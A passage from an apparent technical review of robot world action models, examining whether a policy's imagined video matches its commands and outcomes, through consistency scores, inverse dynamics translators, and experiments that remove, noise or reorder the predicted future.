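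The GreenWAM researchers conclude that DreamZero's explanation, that failures come from the imagined video, holds in scenes unlike the training data. In familiar scenes, they conclude that the policy predicts correctly but chooses the wrong actions. These findings are consistent with DreamZero's results, because Ye and colleagues tested it in new places with new objects. Given GreenWAM's results, though, applying DreamZero's explanation to familiar scenes would require further evidence.

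But the two papers also classify failures differently. GreenWAM's review would count DreamZero's marker run as a correct prediction, because the video showed the handover that took place. DreamZero attributes such a failure to the video because it shows the wrong plan, while GreenWAM attributes it to the actions because the video correctly shows their result. When the video and the commands share a wrong plan, comparing frames can't show which went wrong first, or whether an earlier layer caused both errors.

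For someone who wants to know what the robot will do, this dispute matters less than whether the imagined video matches the camera recording. In GreenWAM's clean scenes, the two usually matched, even when the robot failed. A viewer could in principle have seen the blocks going into the wrong order, but only shortly before the robot made the mistake, because each video covers only about a second.

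A training experiment gives some support to the idea that better prediction helps in changed scenes. The researchers continued training one policy in two ways. One version trained only on generating video and actions together, while the other used a tenth of its examples for predicting video from given actions or from a starting image. The extra video training raised success by 8.0% in randomized scenes and made no significant difference in clean ones.

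This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the training and saw the result. But it doesn't establish that the policy uses its video when it acts, because the benefit may have come through general features that the video and action networks share.

### Motion prediction in open-ended settings

RoboTwin's randomized scenes keep the same 50 tasks. In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) consider settings where the task can be new as well. They report that existing WAMs frequently predict the wrong motion in these settings, which leads to wrong actions. They say this happens because general video generators learn to make attractive footage rather than precise physical motion, and because adding action components to a video model can damage its ability to generalize.

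Their finding agrees with DreamZero's account, but they take part of it from earlier work and don't report how many WAM runs had a wrong video followed by a wrong action. They measured related questions instead. In one test, they gave several video models 50 pictures of robot scenes, each with an instruction, and a GPT-based judge decided whether the generated video followed the instruction. Wan2.1, the general video model that both DreamZero and their own policy start from, succeeded 4% of the time. NVIDIA's largest Cosmos 3 model reached 78%, and their own video model reached 90%.

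These figures show how much a video model's training affects whether it depicts the requested task. No robot executed anything in this test, so it can't measure whether the videos match what a robot does. A video can depict the requested task even when the robot does something else, and DreamZero's marker video matched the robot's actions but not the instruction.

Guo and colleagues also compare success rates on LIBERO and on a harder version that recombines familiar objects, layouts and goals into new tasks. Cosmos Policy falls from 98.5% to 10.5%, and their own policy from 98.8% to 63.9%. We would expect Cosmos Policy's drop if WAMs predict the wrong motion on new tasks, but bad videos can't be the whole explanation, because π0.5, a VLA that generates no video, also falls from 96.9% to 26.8%.

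Their policy would also be awkward to test by comparing frames. For robots, its video model predicts eight seconds, but its action network generates only two seconds of commands. A tester can compare the first two seconds of video with the result of those commands. The policy hasn't yet generated commands for the other six seconds, and the plan may change before it does.

### A score for each prediction

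GreenWAM's grouping can't separate hard tasks from bad predictions within a task. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, May 2026) addresses this by comparing episodes of the same task. It studies "action-state consistency", which the researchers compute by executing the commands and comparing the predicted observation with the real one. This measures the prediction's accuracy, although the name suggests agreement between the video and the commands.

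Their score for a prediction made at time $t$ is

$$c_t = \exp\!\big(-0.1 \, d(o_{t+\Delta}, \hat{o}_{t+\Delta})\big)$$

Here $\hat{o}_{t+\Delta}$ is the predicted observation, $o_{t+\Delta}$ is the real one, and $d$ is the mean squared difference between them in latent form. A perfect prediction has $d = 0$ and scores 1, while $d = 1$ scores about 0.90 and $d = 5$ about 0.61. The researchers use the scores only to rank predictions. A score of 0.90 doesn't mean a 90% probability, because the factor 0.1 is arbitrary and with 0.2 the score for $d = 1$ would be about 0.82.

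Some tasks are easier to predict than others, so each episode's average is converted into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above or below the task's mean. If a task's episodes average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.02, an episode that scores 0.93 has a z-score of +1.5.

They applied this to two models from the previous section. Cosmos Policy ran on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of 24 kitchen tasks, and LingBot-VA ran on RoboTwin 2.0. Both models' predictions were more accurate on average in successful episodes than in failed ones, by 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA. Because the models ran on different benchmarks, these numbers don't show that one predicts better than the other.

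If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, these gaps mean that a random successful episode scores higher than a random failed one about 70% of the time for Cosmos Policy and 76% for LingBot-VA, compared with 50% if accuracy and success were unrelated. Accuracy is therefore linked to success, but the scores of successful and failed episodes overlap a lot.

Ruan and colleagues report stronger results for predicting success from the score. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random success outscores a random failure, was 0.77 for Cosmos Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. However, they excluded tasks where successful episodes did not score higher on average than failed ones.

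The figures of 70% and 76%, which come from all the tasks, show roughly how much this selection makes the score look better than it is. They are approximate because real scores may not follow bell curves. To get the higher figures in practice, a developer would first have to watch the policy succeed and fail at a task to find out whether the score can tell the two apart. On some tasks it does so almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.9, while on others it does little better than chance.

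The paper also shows runs in which the imagined video doesn't match the recording. In one, the policy predicts a closed door when the door is open, and the robot gets stuck. In others, it predicts a grasp that never happens, a free path for an arm that then hits an obstacle, or a mug handle lined up with its rack when it isn't. In such runs the video can show a good plan succeeding, which would reassure a viewer just before the robot fails. DreamZero's marker video, by contrast, would have warned a viewer.

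### Still scenes that score well

On some tasks, such as turning on a sink faucet, failed episodes score higher than successful ones. Ruan and colleagues traced this to what they call background collapse, in which the robot stalls, the scene stops changing, and the predicted frames become almost static too. An unchanging scene is easy to predict, so the failed episode gets a high score.

The example below uses invented latent distances to show how this happens. In the working run, the robot moves an object and the policy predicts the result fairly well. In the stalled run, the arm barely moves and the prediction is a copy of the current image.

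| | Working run | Stalled run |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change in the scene | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Prediction error, $d$ | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Consistency score | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Gain over repeating the last frame | 6 dB | 0 dB |

The stalled run has the better consistency score, although its prediction contains no information about motion. Comparing against GreenWAM's baseline would reveal this, because repeating the last frame predicts a stalled scene equally well. But GreenWAM doesn't subtract the baseline when it compares success with LPIPS, so its most accurate group could also include stalled runs. Such failures would make the link between accuracy and success look weaker than it is.

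Ruan and colleagues tested their explanation by measuring how much the latent image changes over each prediction period. Larger changes went with lower scores, with correlations of −0.47 for Cosmos Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA. On the tasks where failed episodes tend to score higher than successful ones, the amount of change dropped sharply as failed episodes went on, as it would if the robot had stalled.

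They describe two common causes of this state. The policy may stop making useful movements, as though it had finished the task, or the object may leave the camera's view and end up somewhere the training data rarely covered.

If an imagined video shows the robot staying still and the robot does stay still, the video correctly predicts what the robot will do. A viewer who knows the task could see from the video that nothing is happening. But an accurate video doesn't mean that the robot is succeeding. If the video shows an unchanged table while the arm is pushing an object around, the video is wrong about what the robot does.

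### Choosing a chunk before executing it

The consistency score can be computed only after the robot has acted, because it requires the real observation. An alarm based on this kind of error could therefore stop the next chunk, but not the one that produced the error. Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by using a simulator, which, unlike a real kitchen, can be returned to a saved state. They had Cosmos Policy generate eight candidate chunks, executed each one from the same saved state, reset the simulator, and chose the chunk whose prediction had been most accurate.

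Success on RoboCasa rose from 66.6% to 68.0%, a small gain for a method that tries out every candidate before choosing. The method picks the chunk whose result the policy predicted most accurately, which may not be the chunk that helps most with the task.

A substitute proposed for real robots does not require executing the candidate actions before choosing among them. The policy imagines eight futures, the method averages them in latent form, and the robot executes the action chunk whose imagined future is closest to the average. This assumes that individual errors partly cancel, making the average a better guess at the real future than any single prediction.

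With this consensus method, success rose from 66.6% to 67.3% for Cosmos Policy and from 90.2% to 93.0% for LingBot-VA. Choosing candidates by Cosmos Policy's own learned estimate of how well each would turn out worked about as well, at 67.4%. Cosmos Policy's gain on RoboCasa amounts to about eight extra successes in 1,200 attempts, and each rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the gain could easily be chance. LingBot-VA's gain, about 14 successes in 500 attempts, is more promising but not conclusive. Success also rose as the number of candidates increased from one to eight, which gives the method some further support.

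The consensus score compares imagined videos only with one another, so a mistake they all share doesn't lower it. If all eight videos wrongly show a clean grasp of a cup with a wet handle, they will still agree closely. The score can also be unhelpful when there are two good plans. If four videos show the robot reaching for a cup on the left and four show it reaching for an identical cup on the right, the average blends the two plans, and a video's closeness to that average doesn't indicate which plan is better.

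## Checking the video against the model's own commands

A tester can check whether the video matches the commands before the robot moves, but has to convert one into the other first, because the video consists of pixels and the commands are numbers. The usual tool is an inverse dynamics model, which infers commands from video. In a planner that generates the video first, this model supplies the robot's commands, so the match depends on how accurately it infers them. In a model that generates video and commands together, a tester can run a separate inverse dynamics model on the video and compare its output with the model's own commands.

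### Translating a video into commands

Du, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced UniPi, the original video-first planner, in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*. They argued that video plans are "naturally interpretable by humans, making action verification and plan diagnosis easy".

Du and colleagues give little evidence that UniPi's imagined videos match what the robot does. They show an imagined video beside the simulated execution and describe the two as roughly aligned, but they don't measure the difference. UniPi did complete about 60% of simulated block-placing tasks, compared with 19% or less for the alternatives, so its commands must have captured much of what the videos showed. For real robot scenes, they didn't execute any commands. They used a classifier on the last frame of each video, which labeled 77.1% of the videos as showing a completed task. That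 figure measures how often the videos depict success, and the commands might still have failed to reproduce it.

*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) focuses on the translator, which it calls faithful if its actions "reliably reproduce the predicted visual transition when executed". This is stricter than requiring the actions to agree with the video, because the predicted motion must also happen when the robot carries them out. The paper's system, VERA, pairs a video model that generates no actions with a separate inverse dynamics model for each type of robot.

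VERA's translator relies on a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For every pixel $p$ in an image $o$, a network predicts a matrix $J(p, o)$ that relates a small change in the commands, $\delta a$, to the pixel's movement across the image, $\delta p$:

$$\delta p = J(p, o)\,\delta a$$

The network learns this from recorded pairs of frames with known actions. The recordings don't have to show useful tasks, so a robot can collect them by moving at random. To translate an imagined video, a standard motion estimator measures how far each pixel moves between two frames, $v(p)$. The translator then finds the commands that best explain all of this movement:

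$$\hat{\delta a} = \arg\min_{\delta a} \sum_p \lVert J(p, o)\,\delta a - v(p) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \delta a \rVert^2$$

The last term favours small commands when the image gives little information. Suppose there is one pixel and one command, with $\lambda = 1$. If a full unit of the command moves the pixel by 10 and the video shows a movement of 5, the estimated command is 50/101, or about 0.495, close to the correct 0.5. If the arm is moving straight towards the camera, a full unit might move the pixel by only 0.1. The correct command of 0.5 then appears in the video as a movement of 0.05, but the estimate is about 0.005, a hundred times too small. The paper acknowledges that translation gets worse when the predicted motion is barely visible.

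Most earlier translators are unstructured, meaning a network takes two frames and outputs commands directly. The researchers compared unstructured translators with the Jacobian model on a simulated finger, varying the number of joints and the amount of training data. Only the Jacobian model still recovered the motion faithfully as they added joints, and with five joints it needed about half as much data. They then tested both kinds with the same video planner on three simulated tasks.

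| Task | Command dimensions | Success, unstructured | Success, Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block on a table | 2 | 74.4% | 92.5% |
| Manipulation with a robot arm | 7 | 0.0% | 94.0% |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 16 | 0.0% | 70.0% |

The planner was the same in each comparison, so the failures in the third column came from the translation. But the Jacobian itself probably helps less than the table suggests, because the unstructured model didn't receive the measured pixel movement. A third model, also unstructured but given this measurement, recovered the arm's commands with less error than the Jacobian model (0.09 against 0.19) but did worse on the hand. The researchers didn't report its success rate.

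On a real arm with simple instructions, VERA succeeded 60% of the time and DreamZero 90%. When VERA failed, its imagined video consistently showed the task being completed, but the commands didn't reproduce it, so the video would have falsely reassured a viewer. DreamZero's robots usually did what the video showed, so a viewer could have caught many of their mistakes in advance. VERA did better on harder instructions, such as pressing the button that matches a wrench's colour, where DreamZero often went to the wrong object. Keeping the planner separate seems to have preserved better plans but weakened the match between the video and what the robot did.

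Other translators vary just as widely. In real-world replay tests, *TC-IDM* (2026) found that one earlier inverse dynamics model, AVDC, drifted over time and failed almost entirely on hard tasks, while another, AnyPos, still completed some of them.

### Convincing videos of motions that don't work

If the motion in a video would fail, translating it accurately into robot commands won't make it succeed. In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) separated video errors from translation errors by keeping the inverse dynamics model, which does the translating, frozen and changing only the videos they gave it. They pretrained this model on 9,637 hours of data and tested it on tasks that were not in its training data. The generated videos came from two general video models, Cosmos and WAN2.2, which don't produce commands.

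On LIBERO, replaying the recorded actions succeeded 72.3% of the time. Replaying actions that the translator recovered from the recorded videos succeeded 57.0% of the time, so the translator lost some information but was usable. With actions recovered from generated videos, success fell to 0.4% for Cosmos and 0.3% for WAN2.2. Even with 50 generated videos for each starting scene, at least one led to success in only 5.9% of scenes for Cosmos and 4.6% for WAN2.2.

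Zhao and colleagues had three people rate each of 200 videos per model without knowing the outcome. By majority vote, the raters judged 77% of the Cosmos videos and 75% of the WAN2.2 videos plausible. About two-thirds appeared to complete the task, but only one video in each set of 200 led to a successful execution.

The researchers traced the failures to the gripper and its contact with objects. The models rendered the background well, but their grippers looked flat, had fingers in impossible positions, or contradicted the observed scene. To test how much small errors matter, the researchers shifted the contact region by four pixels in short recorded clips. Success fell from 75.5% to 23.0%, although raters still found 86.0% of the clips plausible. A comparable edit to the background left success at 72.5%. In generated clips, replacing the background with the correct pixels raised success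 from 1.5% to 3.0%, while replacing the contact region raised it to 32.0%.

They then retrained the video models with an extra penalty. The frozen inverse dynamics model inferred actions from each generated frame, and the penalty grew as these actions moved further from the recorded actions and from the actions the same model inferred from the recorded frame. With videos from the retrained models, success on LIBERO rose to 47.0% for WAN2.2 and 51.7% for Cosmos. The inverse dynamics model had not changed, so the gain came from better videos. The share of videos that raters found plausible rose much less, to 88.0% for WAN2.2 and 89.5% for Cosmos.

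A video model trained this way might learn to produce patterns that suit one inverse dynamics model without showing the right motion. To check, the researchers tested the WAN2.2 videos with two other inverse dynamics models on the changed scenes of LIBERO-Plus. Success rose from 1.8% to 26.8% with one and from 0.9% to 30.8% with the other, so most of the improvement did not depend on the original inverse dynamics model. *EVA* (2026) uses a related training signal that penalises a video if the actions recovered from it are jerky or exceed the robot's speed and acceleration limits.

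These experiments test whether the motion in a video would work, not whether a joint model's commands match its video. They are still relevant to that question because an error of a few pixels, which a viewer would probably miss, can turn a grasp into a near miss. Comparing the video with the commands therefore requires precise measurement.

Some methods of extracting robot motion from video lose a lot of information even when the video shows an actual run, so a low success rate can't all be blamed on the generated video. In *Dream.exe*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) extracted motion by tracking points and estimating their depth. The general video generators they tested succeeded on 4% to 17% of 101 simulated tasks. Videos of actual robot runs, processed in the same way, reached only 60.4%. Replacing the estimated depth with the simulator's true depth raised this to 98.1%.

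The paper also reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between a model's physical plausibility, as scored by AI judges, and its success rate. The paper's human ratings correlate with success at about 0.64 across the same eleven model variants. Human ratings evidently carried some information about which models worked better, but eleven variants is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't show that people can pick out individual bad videos.

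### Scoring a joint model before it acts

Zhang and colleagues suggest that generating video and commands together can make them more consistent, because the network learns them as a pair. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) describes WISE, a method that checks how well the video and commands match in each case. The policy generates four candidates, each with a video and a chunk of commands. Without changing the policy, WISE scores all four, and the robot executes the commands from the best one.

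The agreement check begins by running an inverse dynamics model on the candidate's video. This model sees only images. It outputs the actions $\tilde{a}$ that the video appears to show, and WISE compares them with the proposed commands $a$:

$$L = \frac{1}{Hd}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{|\tilde{a}_{h,j} - a_{h,j}|}{\sigma_j}, \qquad r_{\text{motion}} = e^{-L}$$

Here $H$ is the number of commands in the chunk, $d$ is the number of continuous values in each command, and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of value $j$ in the training data. Dividing by $\sigma_j$ puts quantities such as speeds and angles on a common scale. A perfect match scores 1, and an average gap of one standard deviation scores about 0.37. WISE's gripper score is the share of steps at which the video and the commands match on whether the gripper is open or closed. The consistency score is the average of the motion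 and gripper scores.

WISE adds two other scores, also between 0 and 1. The validity score falls when the commands exceed the robot's limits or change too abruptly. The progress score comes from Robometer, a separate model that uses the last imagined frame to estimate how much of the task is complete.

In the following invented example, each chunk has four commands, the only continuous value is sideways speed, and its standard deviation is 2 cm/s.

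| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded speeds (cm/s) | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Speeds recovered from the video | 4, 3, 5, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Average gap, $L$ | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Motion score | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Gripper steps that match | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Consistency score | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Validity score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Progress score | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Total | 2.19 | 2.06 |

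The robot would execute candidate A, although B's video shows more progress. But if B's video showed the task fully completed, its progress score would be 1.00 and its total 2.26, and the robot would execute B despite the mismatch. Because WISE adds the scores, poor agreement lowers a candidate's total but doesn't rule it out.

Ahmed and colleagues tested WISE on two policies. With NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Edge on ten RoboLab tasks, success rose from 3 of 50 episodes (6.0%) to 12 of 50 (24.0%), an increase that chance would rarely produce. With a version of DreamZero on LIBERO, success rose from 75.1% to 78.3% over 2,000 episodes for each method. Each rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the gain is small but probably real.

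It is harder to say how much of this came from checking agreement. Choosing by consistency alone gave 16.0% on RoboLab, or 8 successes in 50, which is five more than the unaided policy and could be due to chance. The progress score alone gave 20.0%, and the future-consensus method, which compares the imagined videos only with one another, gave 18.0%. The researchers did not run WISE with only the consistency score removed. They recalculated its choices from their logs and found that without it WISE would have picked a different candidate in 16.8% of decisions on RoboLab and 30.4% on LIBERO. They don't know whether those choices would have been worse.

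The method also slows the robot down. The average RoboLab episode went from about 15 minutes to 51, or 3.4 times as long, and the average LIBERO episode took 3.5 times as long. Much of the extra time comes from generating four candidates. A developer who wanted only a warning could score a single candidate and replan when the video and commands disagree. Ahmed and colleagues suggest this use but haven't tested it.

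### Errors that an agreement check can miss

The consistency score depends on the accuracy of the inverse dynamics model, which may be poor on generated frames even if it is good on camera images. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026) tested for this problem in video models for navigation. Its inverse dynamics model's error in estimating forward motion was 0.35 metres larger on generated frames than on real ones. Compressing and decoding real frames added only 0.008 metres of error, so compression doesn't explain the difference. Either the generated video showed the wrong motion or the inverse dynamics model estimated it incorrectly, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

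A geometric method can provide a separate check because it calculates motion from the positions of points in the images, not from learned links between images and actions. *KineBench* (2026) evaluates generated robot videos this way. Zhao and colleagues also used a geometric method on 300 cases in which the recorded actions worked and the gripper was visible. It succeeded in 92.0% of cases with recorded frames and 3.0% with generated ones. Their inverse dynamics model had similar success rates of 93.7% and 2.0%, so a misreading by one method is unlikely to explain why the generated videos failed.

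An inverse dynamics model can also hide a real mismatch between the video and the commands, because its estimate for unclear frames reflects the demonstrators' habits. A policy trained on similar demonstrations may issue commands that match that estimate even though the video shows something else. With the two identical cups, suppose the demonstrators usually went left and a blurry video shows the gripper drifting right. The policy might command a move to the left and the inverse dynamics model might infer one, so the video and commands would score as a good match. Zhao and colleagues raise a related concern, that training on the test environment may let such a model compensate for distorted video.

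The design in *Action Images* (Zhen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) could avoid the need for this kind of inference. The model generates its commands as a second video, in which coloured spots mark where the gripper should be and how it should be turned. A geometric procedure converts the spots from two camera views into commands. Nothing in the design forces the spots to line up with the gripper in the imagined video, but a tester could lay one video over the other and measure the distance between them in pixels.

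A video can also match the commands but wrongly predict their result. Ahmed and colleagues show two such failures of accuracy from Cosmos 3 Edge. In one, the video shows a banana staying close to the gripper, but the real attempt pushed the banana away. In the other, the video shows a yogurt moving far, but it hardly moved when the robot executed the commands. The researchers expect such failures to be more common when the video and commands disagree, but they don't report consistency scores for these two cases or directly test whether disagreement predicts failure. WISE's inverse dynamics model recovers the robot's motion but not the banana's, so a video in which the gripper moves exactly as commanded can get a high consistency score even if the real banana rolls away.

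## Changing or removing the imagined video

To test whether a policy relies on its imagined video, researchers have to remove the video, damage it, or disable the parts of the network that process it, because comparing frames can't show this. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, and their results look contradictory. Removing the video often barely affects a policy's performance, yet disabling parts of the video network can make a robot fail at almost every task.

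### Learning from video, acting without it

Training a robot policy to predict video may teach it how objects move, and generating a video at run time may give it a forecast to act on. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Fast-WAM* by training four versions of one model, which joins a five-billion-parameter video network to a one-billion-parameter action network.

In the version called Fast-WAM, a mask stops the model from using future frames to produce commands. The model learns to predict video during training, but at run time it encodes only the current image and generates no future frames. A second version generates video and commands together, and a third generates the video first. The fourth has Fast-WAM's structure but is never trained to predict video.

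| Version | Trains on video prediction | Generates a future at run time | Success on RoboTwin | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint generation | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video then action | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Generating a future at run time raised scores by about a point on one benchmark and lowered them by about a point on the other. Leaving out video training lowered scores by eight points on RoboTwin and four on LIBERO. On a real towel-folding task, the version without video training succeeded 10% of the time, far less often than the other three. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the main value of video prediction may come from its use in training. Fast-WAM is also faster, taking 190 milliseconds per chunk compared with 810 for the video-then-action version.

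This is good evidence that a policy can do without an imagined video on these tasks. It doesn't show that the two versions with a video ignore it, because each version was trained separately and Fast-WAM had to learn to act without one. Even if the versions succeed equally often, that doesn't tell us what a version with a video would do if the video were wrong.

Yuan and colleagues also tested their models on scenes that resembled the training scenes. They trained on 25,000 demonstrations from RoboTwin's randomized scenes and 2,500 from clean ones, so the randomized setting was in distribution for their models. It was out of distribution for GreenWAM, which was trained only on clean scenes.

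### Changed scenes and new tasks

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, repeated the comparison outside the training distribution. Using Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings, they trained two policies that differ only in whether the commands have access to the future positions in the video network. On LIBERO, the policy with access scored 97.8% and the one without scored 96.9%. On the changed scenes of LIBERO-Plus, the same policies scored 67.7% and 53.8%. Versions retrained with only 10 demonstrations per task, instead of 40 to 50, scored 97.0% and 88.5%.

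The two policies differed most on tasks whose commands neither had been trained on. Zhou and colleagues withheld one of LIBERO's four suites at a time, then trained the video network, but not the action network, on recordings of the withheld tasks. The policy with access to the future completed 69.9% of them, and the policy without access completed 5.9%. Without those recordings, both completed less than 7%. What the video network learned from the recordings evidently affected the commands mainly through the future positions.

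Other matched comparisons show a similar pattern. Tang and colleagues compared joint generation with decoupled prediction, and two-way exchange with an action-then-video design. The relevant difference in each pair is that only the first design can use the future video when generating commands. On LIBERO-Plus, this access raised success by 16.1 points in the first pair and 14.9 in the second. On RoboCasa-GR1, where a simulated humanoid performs familiar tabletop tasks, it lowered success by 2.3 and 4.0 points. Because the two benchmarks use different robots, this contrast between familiar and changed scenes is less controlled than Zhou and colleagues' comparison of LIBERO with LIBERO-Plus.

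Tang and colleagues also tested policies on DROID, a collection of real-robot recordings. The interleaved design predicted the recorded commands with a mean squared error of 0.0666, against 0.0730 for the decoupled design. No robot executed these predictions, and the two designs differ in more than access to the future, so the result adds only modest support.

In *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built their own versions of Fast-WAM and a joint model. The joint model scored higher than Fast-WAM by 2.5 points on RoboCasa with full training data, by 8.1 with a tenth of the data, and by 10.4 on LIBERO-Plus.

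### A future made of noise

Access to the future positions helps in changed scenes, but the policy may not need a finished video. Zhou and colleagues took the trained policy that had this access and varied how long its video network ran. The network normally makes ten passes, each removing some noise from the future frames. In the shortest test, they ran it once, while the future frames were still pure noise, and held the resulting internal states fixed for the rest of the command generation.

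On one LIBERO suite, this single pass beat the policy without access by 8 to 90 points across four tests of generalization. Running more passes added at most 1.8 points, and in one test it lowered success by at least 1.6 points. No retraining took place between these runs, so the comparison is a good test of whether finishing the video matters. The commands relied on the states that the video network computes at the future positions, and depended very little on the picture those states would produce.

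Designers are already removing the later denoising passes. Zhou and colleagues' model, Simple-WAM, makes one pass over noise and scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, above both policies in their comparison. *iWAM* (2026) also computes the robot's commands from its internal states after a single pass. *Long-WAM* (2026) stops denoising at a noise level of 0.9 and does not decode the predicted future into pixels. Like ForeWAM, all three models run without producing a video that a person could watch.

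### Switching the future off in one model

Separately trained policies can differ for reasons unrelated to the video. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-WAM*, avoided this problem by training one set of weights to generate commands both with and without the imagined future. They then ran both modes from the same starting states with the same random seeds. The model was trained in both modes, so removing the imagined future did not create a situation outside its training.

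They call the difference between the two resulting command chunks the action delta, $\Delta a = a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}$. If $r$ is the correction that would turn the commands without the future into the expert's commands, and each chunk contains $D$ values, the imagined future reduces the mean squared error by

$$u = \frac{2\langle r, \Delta a\rangle - \lVert \Delta a \rVert^2}{D}$$

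The first term raises $u$ when the shift is in the right direction, and the second lowers $u$ more as the shift grows. Suppose there is a single value, and without the video the gripper would stop 2 centimetres short of the expert's position. A shift of 1 centimetre forwards gives $u = 3$, because the squared error falls from 4 to 1. A shift of 4 centimetres gives $u = 0$, because the gripper overshoots by 2 centimetres and the squared error is still 4. A larger shift makes the error worse than it would be without the video, even though the shift is in the right direction.

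On average, the imagined future hardly affected success. It raised the success rate on LIBERO from 97.4% to 98.2% and lowered it on RoboTwin from 91.9% to 91.1%. The gain on LIBERO's long tasks was larger, at 2.4 percentage points. On real robots, the policy succeeded in 45 of 60 attempts with the imagined future and 47 of 60 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With the imagined future, success on two RoboTwin tasks fell far more than the average suggests, by 54 points on pressing a stapler and by 34 on placing a can in a basket. No other task lost more than 2.5 points, and 26 of the 50 changed by at most one. The stapler result comes from 200 paired episodes with identical weights, so chance can't explain it. The commands in that task must have depended on the imagined future, and this lowered success. Yuan and colleagues' two versions with a video also lost between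 33 and 43 points on these tasks, so the drops are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

An unchanged success rate is weaker evidence. If changing the imagined video shifts the gripper's path by a centimetre and the robot still picks up the cup, the commands depended on the video even though the success rate stays the same. So the small average effects don't establish that the policy ignores its video on ordinary tasks.

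Zhang and colleagues then trained a small correction for the shifts, using recorded futures to work out which shifts helped. This reduced the losses on the two tasks to 6 and 14 points. They also trained a gate to predict, before a video is generated, whether it would help. On RoboTwin, the success rate rose to 93.3% with the gate. The gate skipped the video in 75.5% of decisions, so a person supervising the robot would have no imagined video to watch for those decisions.

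The effect may also vary within a task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 real-robot trials on five long tasks, such as handing over a plate. They compared a joint model with a variant that produced commands without access to the imagined future. More of the variant's failures came early, while the robot was searching for an object or approaching it. The researchers also disturbed different parts of the imagined future and found that success depended more on the middle and distant frames before contact, and more on the nearest frames during grasping and placement.

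The video seems to matter most before the arm reaches an object, which is encouraging for a viewer who wants to know which object the arm will go to. But the first comparison uses shares of failures, not failure rates. If a variant fails more often during the approach, fewer attempts reach the grasping stage, so the share of failures during grasping falls automatically.

### Adding noise and reversing the order

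Tang and colleagues altered the generated future while their joint and two-way policies were running. In these policies, the future consists of two latent slots, the first for the nearer part and the second for the later part. In one intervention, they mixed fixed noise into both slots at strengths of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, preserving each channel's mean and variance. In the other, they swapped the two slots during the last 25%, 50% or 100% of the denoising. They kept the current camera image the same throughout.

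| Strongest intervention | Change in commands, familiar scenes | Change in success, familiar scenes | Change in commands, changed scenes | Change in success, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in noise | Under 1% | No substantial change | Under 1% | No substantial change |
| Swapping the two slots | 2.3% to 2.4% | Down 6.1 to 11.1 points | 12.8% to 14.4% | Down 24.2 to 32.4 points |

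The swap is direct evidence that the policies rely on the imagined future, because the weights, the camera image and the instruction didn't change. The researchers conclude that the imagined future influences the commands mainly through its order in time, and that the policies largely tolerate corruption of its exact content.

If that holds generally, the video is a less reliable way to check a plan. A viewer mostly looks at content, such as which cup the gripper goes to, whether the fingers close around the handle, and whether a glass stands in the way. A policy that responds to the video's order but not its content might show the gripper at the left cup and send the arm to the right one.

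The experiment doesn't support that much, though. If the noise has the same variance as the latents and the two get equal weight, the mixture still has a correlation of $0.5/\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$ with the original, so much of the original future survives. Noise also varies from place to place while the outline of an arm does not, so a network can easily recover the outline. A noisy video of a gripper reaching for a cup can therefore still show which cup it is reaching for.

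The policies had probably also learned to cope with such noise. Tang and colleagues built them in the Fast-WAM framework, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the action network in their version of it trains on futures at every noise level, including half-noisy ones.

The swap also changes the content the policy receives in each slot. Suppose the first slot shows the gripper halfway to the cup and the second shows it at the cup. After the swap, the first slot shows the gripper at the cup, which is clear but wrong for that moment, and more misleading than noise. The fall in success could come from the reversed order, from the wrong content in each slot, or from an arrangement absent from the network's training data.

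This also helps reconcile the swap with the single-pass result. A policy that receives only noise at the future positions can compute its forecast from the camera image and the instruction, so it can do well without a finished video. If it instead receives a clear but wrong future, it may follow that future or be thrown off by the conflict with the camera image.

Noise can do much more damage when a policy represents the future compactly. LAWA, the model that Li and colleagues introduced alongside their comparison, generates a short sequence of codes for the coming movements instead of video. In familiar RoboCasa scenes, adding strong noise to these codes cut its success rate from 80.8% to 52.2%, and shuffling their order cut it to 56.4%. Codes that leave out the background have less redundancy than video latents, so noise destroys more of what the commands need. The noise was also stronger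 than in Tang and colleagues' test, so the two drops aren't directly comparable. LAWA's commands depend on the content of its plan, but it generates no video for a person to watch.

### Disabling parts of the video network

In *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) intervened inside the network. A transformer's attention consists of many parallel units called attention heads. The researchers looked for heads with two functions and set their outputs to zero while the robot ran.

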